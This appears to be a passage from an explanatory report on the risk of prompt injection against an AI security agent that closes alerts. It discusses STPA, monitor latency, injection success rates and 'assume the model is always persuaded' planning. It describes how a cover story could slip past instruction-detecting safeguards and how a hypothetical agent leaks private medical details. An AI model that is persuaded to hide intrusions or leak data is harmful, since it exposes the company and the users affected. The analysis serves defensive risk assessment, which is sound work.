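The company could also break the loop without measuring anything, by using ordinary software to enforce the evidence rule and make the agent cite the original log entry. An outsider's claim could still spread through the notes, but the agent couldn't close an alert based on a note alone.

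### Harm when every part works

Attack trees resemble fault trees, which trace an accident back to the parts that failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that fault trees and similar methods miss dangers that arise from interactions between parts when no part has failed. These methods also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual problem may not have.

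Suppose the head of a company's security team judges the agent by how many of its closed alerts analysts later reopen. The analysts reopen very few because they trust the agent and seldom look at closed alerts. The head concludes that the agent is accurate and lets it close medium-severity alerts too. The company has given the agent more power because of a number that also falls when people stop checking, even though the software works as specified, everyone follows the rules and there is no attacker.

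An analyst who already suspected this could add it to a tree. The tree for closed alerts combines parts that work correctly, such as a web server that records what visitors send. But asking "how could an attacker reach the root?" doesn't lead naturally to the head's choice of statistic.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from control instead of failure. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives instructions to the process it controls and receives feedback about the result. An analyst works through these steps:

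1. List the losses that nobody would accept, such as stolen customer records.
2. Identify the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions.
3. Draw who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives.
4. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
5. Work out why a controller might take that unsafe action, for example because feedback is late or misleading.
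6. Write constraints that would prevent it.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies the method to a medical robot, lists the ways in which an action can be unsafe. For two of the security agent's actions, the answers might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Closing an alert | Isolating a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does it when it shouldn't | A real intrusion drops out of view | An employee can't work |
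| The agent doesn't do it when it should | False alarms bury a real alert | Malware spreads |
| The timing is wrong | The agent closes the alert before late log entries arrive | The agent acts after the intruder has moved to a server |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The alert stays closed after new evidence appears | Someone reconnects the laptop while it is still infected |

The questions resemble the guide words for abuse cases, but STPA also examines the people and policies above the agent. In the example, the head of security is a controller, permission to close alerts is a control action, and the number of reopened alerts is misleading feedback. A suitable constraint would let the head widen the agent's authority only after analysts have checked a random sample of the alerts it closed.

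### STPA applied to language-model agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and accidentally reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool does what it should.

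They list everyone affected, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. For example, the user values privacy, so one loss would be the release of private details. From this they derive a requirement that emails contain only essential information, and then a rule that software can enforce: no email may contain data private to someone other than its recipient. Another rule makes the agent notify every participant after it changes an event. Software outside the agent would check each tool call and allow it, block it or ask the user.

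Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of this design, not a working agent. An automated checker examined every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. This is a stronger result than a low error rate, but it depends on correct labels. If nobody had marked the medical appointment as private, the software would have let the email through.

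Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to examine an imaginary AI company that uses an agent to write its own code, which they described using documents published by real developers. They found that a monitor that reports after 30 minutes may be too slow for an agent that works in seconds. Reviewers checked each change to the code, but nobody checked the combined effect of the changes. There was a named role that could expand the agent's use but none that could reduce it, though the real developers may have a role for reducing use that their documents don't mention.

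*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to look for hazards. The analysis covers the model, the software that checks its answers and the engineer on call, and it produced 29 principles, each tied to a specific point in the tool's code. A company that generates attack trees automatically could examine its generator in the same way.

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts using STPA to draw different control structures and find different hazards, and they describe their own results as exploratory. STPA also gives no probabilities. It can show that a persuaded model would be dangerous, but not how easily someone could persuade it, so it can complement the attack tree but not replace it.

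### Assume the model can be persuaded

Most of these difficulties concern the value of B, and the company could simply stop trying to estimate it. It could assume that any attacker who gets text to the model will persuade it, set B to 1, and assess everything else. For closures that the agent makes alone, the results are:

| Assumptions | Calculation | Chance of reaching the root |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value of B | 0.9 × 0.29 × 0.4 | about 0.11 |
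| The model is always persuaded | 0.9 × 1 × 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Always persuaded, but with far better review of closures | 0.9 × 1 × 0.05 | 0.045 |

With C at 0.05, the company would be safer with a model that is always fooled than it was before with the measured one. To get the same result by improving only the model, it would have to lower B to 0.125 and keep it there through every update and against every new cover story. Assuming the model is always fooled also removes the need to decide whether fixed or adaptive tests are more realistic, and a new model version that is easier to persuade can't make the estimate worse.

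Van hamme and colleagues compare prompt injection to an attacker running code on a computer, where the damage depends on what that code is allowed to do. They therefore trust limits on the agent's tools and permissions more than filters on its input. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, commented on an experiment in which about 6,000 attacks had failed. He accepts that training has made models much harder to attack, but notes that someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed, and still advises against using models where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

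Schneider borrows a simple check for data theft from Willison. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three fixes the problem. The company's agent needs the private logs and the untrusted text, so it should have no way to send messages outside. That would prevent theft of the logs through the agent, but it wouldn't help in case one, where the outsider only needs the alert to close.

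Recent progress is the main argument against such pessimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which inspect incoming text and block dangerous actions. OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. Without the safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 used reasoning. The same safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on the older Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. Limits around a model can therefore protect a company even when the model is easy to fool, which supports the pessimists' advice.

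Those safeguards may be less effective for a security agent because they check for text that resembles an instruction and for tool calls that look dangerous. A cover story that persuades the agent to close a low-severity alert may trigger neither check, since the story contains no instruction and closing such an alert is routine.

Setting B to 1 also discards measured differences between models. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. The company can use B = 1 to decide how much authority the agent should have, and measured rates to choose between models.

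The assumption doesn't settle the value of C either. A persuaded model writes the summary that the analyst reads, so the company has to measure C by giving reviewers misleading summaries. Repeated attempts also remain a problem, because ten independent attempts, each with a 4.5% chance of success, would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What the company gives up

The company deployed the agent for its judgement, so assuming that this judgement always fails removes much of the reason to have the agent. In the earlier example, an analyst needed ten hours to properly review a day's 200 closures. If the company reaches C = 0.05 by having analysts check nearly every closure, the agent saves them very little time.

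In Canale's pipeline, a policy decided in advance what the model could close, which included 25 of the 127 detected attacks. If B = 1, meaning an attacker got the model to close all 25, the other 102 (80%) would still have reached analysts. The company could protect the 25 by never letting the model close anything, but analysts would then face 12 more false alarms a day. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 in the original test, so the extra work would have prevented no misses there, but the model did dismiss four attacks in three later simulated worlds.

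Another way to limit the agent is to let it close an alert only when ordinary software can confirm the reason, such as a planned security test. But if software can confirm the reason, a fixed rule might close the alert without any model. The agent is still useful if the reason is hard to find but easy to check. It could search thousands of log entries for the one that explains an alert, and the software would then check only that entry. If no such entry exists and the verdict depends on weighing unclear evidence, an analyst has to decide.

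Strict rules on the flow of information would make the agent even less useful. Doshi and colleagues note that a tool's output usually joins everything else the model has read and can influence all its later reasoning. The company's agent reads outsiders' text in almost every case, so a rule that blocked any action influenced by such text would block nearly everything it does. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness in exchange for guarantees, and say that agents may be unsuitable for some high-stakes settings.

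A company can't make a security agent safe just by taking its powers away, because a security agent that does nothing lets an intruder continue. For many other agents, doing nothing is safe. A calendar agent that refuses to send an email, for example, causes a small inconvenience.

The company can instead apply B = 1 to each power separately. A persuaded agent that isolates laptops can cut off five within an hour before it has to ask an analyst, and their owners will complain within minutes. If the agent can close alerts, persuading it can hide an intrusion for weeks. The company should therefore let the agent keep the power to isolate a few laptops, even though it looks more dangerous, and restrict the power to close alerts.
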